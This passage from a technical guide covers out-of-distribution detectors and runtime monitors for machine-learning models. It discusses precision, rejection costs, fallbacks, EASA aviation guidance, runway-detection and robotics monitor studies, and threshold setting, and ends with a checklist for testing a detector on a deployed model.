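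| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Shifted inputs | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% (5.2) | 95% (1.1) |
| 10% | 15% (6.5) | 69% (1.5) |
| 1% | 8% (12) | 20% (4.9) |
| 0.1% | 6% (16) | 8% (13) |

In the bottom row, 98% of the flags are on familiar inputs. A flag would be a poor reason to reject an answer here unless errors have very serious consequences, even though the same detector is excellent on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and new-class images.

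The natural alternative to a detector is to reject the model's least confident answers. Among the 10,000 inputs in the earlier example, the perfect detector flagged 1,000 shifted inputs and caught 200 of the model's 740 errors. Suppose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, and the scores of each group follow bell curves of equal width. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident answers would then catch about 360 errors, which would be worthwhile if an error were more than 2.8 times as bad as a referral. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 1,000 referrals with the detector and 2,600 with confidence.

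If there are instead 1,000 inputs from new classes, the model gets all of them wrong, so flagging them with the perfect detector catches at least as many errors as flagging any other 1,000 inputs would.

### What to do with a flagged input

Refusing to answer does little harm when another input can be used instead. A chemist screening a million molecules for a possible drug can skip a flagged one and still have plenty to choose from. But a doctor can't replace one patient with another, so refusing to answer usually means someone else must do the work.

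The detector then hands the decision to a fallback, so it is only as useful as that fallback. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) lists several fallbacks for a vehicle, such as slowing down, asking the driver to take over, or switching to a less effective algorithm that engineers have shown to be safe. The fallback shouldn't share the model's weakness. Fog that hides a stop sign from the camera may also hide it from the driver, so slowing down could be better than asking the driver to take over.

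Flags can also help choose which data to label next. An unfamiliar input that the model gets right can still be worth labelling, because its label shows that the model works in a new region. The number of similar inputs that will arrive later matters more. If a hospital's detector flags 500 scans from a new machine and five pictures of a lens cap, the lens cap pictures may have the highest scores, but labels for the scans will be more useful. Labelling some unflagged inputs at random is also useful, since flagged inputs alone can't reveal errors that the detector misses.

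Fourth, a detector can warn that **past test results no longer apply**. If engineers tested a model on clear photographs and it now receives foggy ones, the accuracy they measured is no longer evidence of how well it performs. This is true even if the model handles fog perfectly, because nobody has tested it on fog.

A detector with poor precision on single inputs can still warn us that the inputs have changed. Suppose it flags 5% of familiar inputs. Among 1,000 familiar inputs a day, we would expect about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the inputs are independent. A day with 100 flags is very strong evidence of a change. The right response is to label a random sample of inputs rather than reject the 100 flagged answers. If accuracy were 80%, a sample of 200 would let us estimate it to within about 6 percentage points.

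### Aviation

Aviation regulators have begun to write these uses into guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, covered systems that assist people or cooperate with them in a 2024 concept paper. It expects developers to build systems that can

- check that inputs stay within the specified operating conditions, in both range and distribution,
- check that outputs stay within the expected performance limits,
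- measure confidence in each output and check that it is high enough, and
- record the results of these checks.

The agency thus treats unfamiliar inputs and low confidence as separate signals. It also expects developers to keep assessing safety after a system enters service, for example by checking for input drift that could affect how well the system generalises.

This guidance is not yet binding regulation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and was still preparing its responses to public comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also drafted a new version of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

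**Operating conditions** are the easiest of these to check. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A model looked for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft had to abort the landing if it found any. The researchers set narrower limits for the model than for the aircraft:

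| Condition | Aircraft | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

At 70 metres the aircraft is operating normally, but people on the ground cover fewer pixels and the model is outside its intended range. An altimeter can detect this without examining the image. The researchers based the limits on the available training data and engineering judgement, so crossing one doesn't mean the model is wrong.

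Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on their runway-finding network. The distribution monitor, described earlier, detects unusual image properties. The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the intended landing approach. The model-scope monitor compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training. The table gives results for 2,212 ordinary test images, 20% of which the network got wrong.

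| Monitor | Images rejected | Error rate among rejected images | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Distribution | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Model scope | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| Operating conditions and model scope | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| All three | 41% | 24% | 48% |

Like the distribution monitor, the operating-conditions monitor was barely better than rejecting images at random. The distribution monitor could improve decisions only if an error was between 4.7 and 5.0 times as bad as a rejection, and the model-scope monitor only if it was between 2.7 and 5.5 times as bad. A wrong runway position during a landing could be far worse than that, which would make it better to reject every image than to trust the accepted ones. The network was small, and some of its errors may have been slight, because the researchers counted a detection as wrong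 unless it overlapped the true runway very closely.

When Dario and colleagues added the distribution monitor to the other two, it rejected another 13% of the images. The network was wrong about 18% of these, the same rate as among all the images that the other two monitors had accepted. On ordinary images, the distribution monitor therefore did no better than random rejection would have. Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because each one added to the number of errors caught, but random rejections would also have added to it. They did not test the network's own confidence as a monitor, so we don't know whether that would have done better.

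Heavily degraded images gave a different result. With the strongest random noise, the distribution monitor rejected every image, but the model-scope monitor rejected only 13%. The network did worse on the images the model-scope monitor accepted, getting 89% of them wrong, compared with 36% of those it rejected. This may be because the monitor examines the features of each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when the network detects none.

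In the thickest fog, the distribution monitor rejected 95% of images, although the network was still right on about 71%. A monitor like this can be nearly useless for choosing which images to reject, yet very good for warning that conditions no longer match those of the test.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The monitor checks whether the network has found the features it needs. The researchers broke down the network's internal features into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges and markings and others to the style of the image. A simple classifier uses the patterns present to estimate whether the network's answer is usable. It rejects the answer by default, and each pattern can only make acceptance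 more likely.

With just 34 of the patterns, the monitor separated usable from unusable images with an AUROC of 0.96. But the unusable images were crops that left out all four corners, so no network could have located the corners. The researchers use "out of model scope" for images that lack the necessary features, whereas elsewhere in this field it means that the model's answer is wrong. They say that errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated aircraft position off by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, so about half of the test images had errors close to or above that level, and the AUROC doesn't measure whether the monitor can detect these errors.

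### Chemistry and robotics

In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for judging QSAR models used in chemical regulation. One is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability. The principles don't fix a single method for defining it, so developers may use different ones, such as distance to the training molecules or ranges of chemical properties.

Regulators can use a stated domain to see which predictions the developer is prepared to defend. Similarity to the training data predicts error better for some kinds of toxicity than for others, so developers should also report the error inside and outside the domain for each kind. Whether a detector is worth using depends on the alternative to the model's prediction, which may be a laboratory test that takes months.

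A robot's learned *policy* turns camera images and other measurements into movements many times per task. A single odd movement may not matter; for example, a robot that drops a cup may still pick it up again. Recent failure detectors for these policies therefore evaluate a whole run. Some check whether the robot's planned movements stay consistent from one moment to the next, while others use a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress.

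A robot arm can often stop safely and ask for help, so a false alarm does little harm. A drone can't stop working in flight, so a detector precision that is acceptable for the arm may be too low for the drone.

### Setting a threshold without examples of failure

Failures are often rare, expensive or dangerous to collect. One solution is to choose a threshold using only successful runs:

1. Collect successful runs that the policy and detector did not train on.
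2. Record the highest detector score in each run.
3. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these runs would exceed it.

With 99 successful runs, we could set the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. If the next run is also successful and comes from the same conditions, its score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This method, a form of *conformal prediction*, controls the false-alarm rate but doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

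Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested what happens when engineers choose a threshold before they know which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. They tested 24 combinations of image dataset, network and monitor against nine threats, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. They chose thresholds using labelled familiar images, either alone or with examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine.

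Thresholds worked best when the researchers had examples of the coming threat and no others. When that threat was unknown, using familiar images alone worked better than adding the eight other threats, which were too varied. Some produced high scores for images the network still got right, and others caused errors with hardly any change in the score. This suggests that published results may be too optimistic if researchers chose their thresholds using examples of the threat they later tested.

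The familiar images did include some of the network's errors, so this isn't quite threshold setting without any failures. The best way to use them was to maximise the *g-mean*:

g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of right answers accepted).

Maximising F1, which is more common than maximising the g-mean, set a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. Maximising the g-mean also gave a better balance than the usual rule of accepting 95% of the network's right answers.

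But the g-mean ignores costs. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers. One threshold catches 90 errors and rejects 1,980 right answers, for a g-mean of 0.85. A stricter condition for rejection catches 60 errors and rejects only 99 right answers, for a g-mean of 0.77. If an error costs ten rejections, the first threshold costs the equivalent of 2,170 rejections and the second only 559. When we know the costs roughly, we should choose the threshold with the lowest total cost:

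total cost = errors accepted × cost of an error + answers rejected × cost of a rejection.

### Can we measure how well a detector finds the unknown?

Engineers who want approval for a safety-critical system must usually argue that dangerous errors are rare enough. Kläs and colleagues object to using a detector's success rate in that argument. We can measure false alarms on familiar inputs, but inputs can be unfamiliar in endless ways, and no test set can represent them all. A detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images in a benchmark might catch 20% of those that occur on the road.

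They show what this means with a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. The target is that it misses no more than 0.2% of signs without a warning. Tests in Germany say nothing reliable about other conditions, so the researchers assume that the component always fails there. If q is the chance that the component is used outside its intended conditions, then

chance of a dangerous error ≤ error rate in tests × (1 − q) + q.

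With q = 0.05%, the error rate in tests must be at most about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. A general detector of unfamiliar images might catch many of the cases counted in q, but we can't subtract any of them from q without a defensible detection rate. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence.

In some narrow cases, though, a detector's success rate can be measured. Suppose half of the cases outside the intended conditions happen because the car has left Germany. A satellite position check could detect this, and the researchers assume it succeeds 99% of the time. The check would then catch 49.5% of all the cases counted in q, which raises the permitted error rate in tests from about 0.15% to 0.175%. Engineers can test the assumed success rate by driving across the border or using past location data.

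The same approach works for other specific conditions. An altitude limit is easy to test, and so is a detector's response to a known level of camera noise or to a runway that is out of frame. Valentin's result is good evidence for the runway case. We can't predict from these tests how the detector will respond to a stop sign with a new design, which belongs to the other half of the cases in the example. This approach therefore only partly answers the objection, but it lets engineers take credit for the checks they can defend.

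Errors in the test labels can matter more than the detector. Showing with 99.99% confidence that the component misses at most 0.2% of signs in Germany requires fewer than 149 misses in a test of 100,000. If 0.1% of the labels might be wrong, Kläs and colleagues lower that limit to 64, because a wrong label could hide a dangerous miss.

### Testing a detector on your own model

A useful test needs the model that will actually be deployed, since a detector that works with one network may fail with another.

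1. **Decide what a rejection means.** Write down what happens to a rejected input and estimate how many rejections an error is worth. A range such as 5 to 20 is enough to start with.
2. **Label the model's errors.** Run the model on familiar inputs that it didn't train on, and mark each answer right or wrong. Recheck a sample of the labels, especially where the model seems to be wrong.
3. **Include several shifts.** Use changes that are likely in practice, such as a new camera, a new site and bad weather, and add new classes if they could occur. Keep the results for each shift separate.
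4. **Choose thresholds without the test shift.** Leave out one shift, set the threshold with familiar inputs or with closely related shifts, and test on the one left out. Repeat this for each shift.
5. **Compare with confidence.** Reject the same number of answers by the detector, by low confidence, by both together and at random. If the detector only matches confidence, it isn't worth adding for this purpose.
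6. **Report AURC and the error rates at the chosen threshold.** AURC compares the methods across all thresholds. The error rates among accepted and rejected answers show whether the cost ratio from the first step falls between them. Calculate both for a realistic mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.
7. **Test the warning separately.** Feed the detector whole batches and measure how often it raises an alarm on familiar batches and on each shift. A detector that failed the fifth step may still pass this one.

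The number of flagged answers to label depends on how accurate the estimate must be. Labeling 250 would let us estimate a precision of 20% to within about 5 percentage points. Rejecting flagged answers would then break even when an error is somewhere between 4 and 6.7 times as bad as a rejection, a range that is often narrow enough to decide whether to use the detector.
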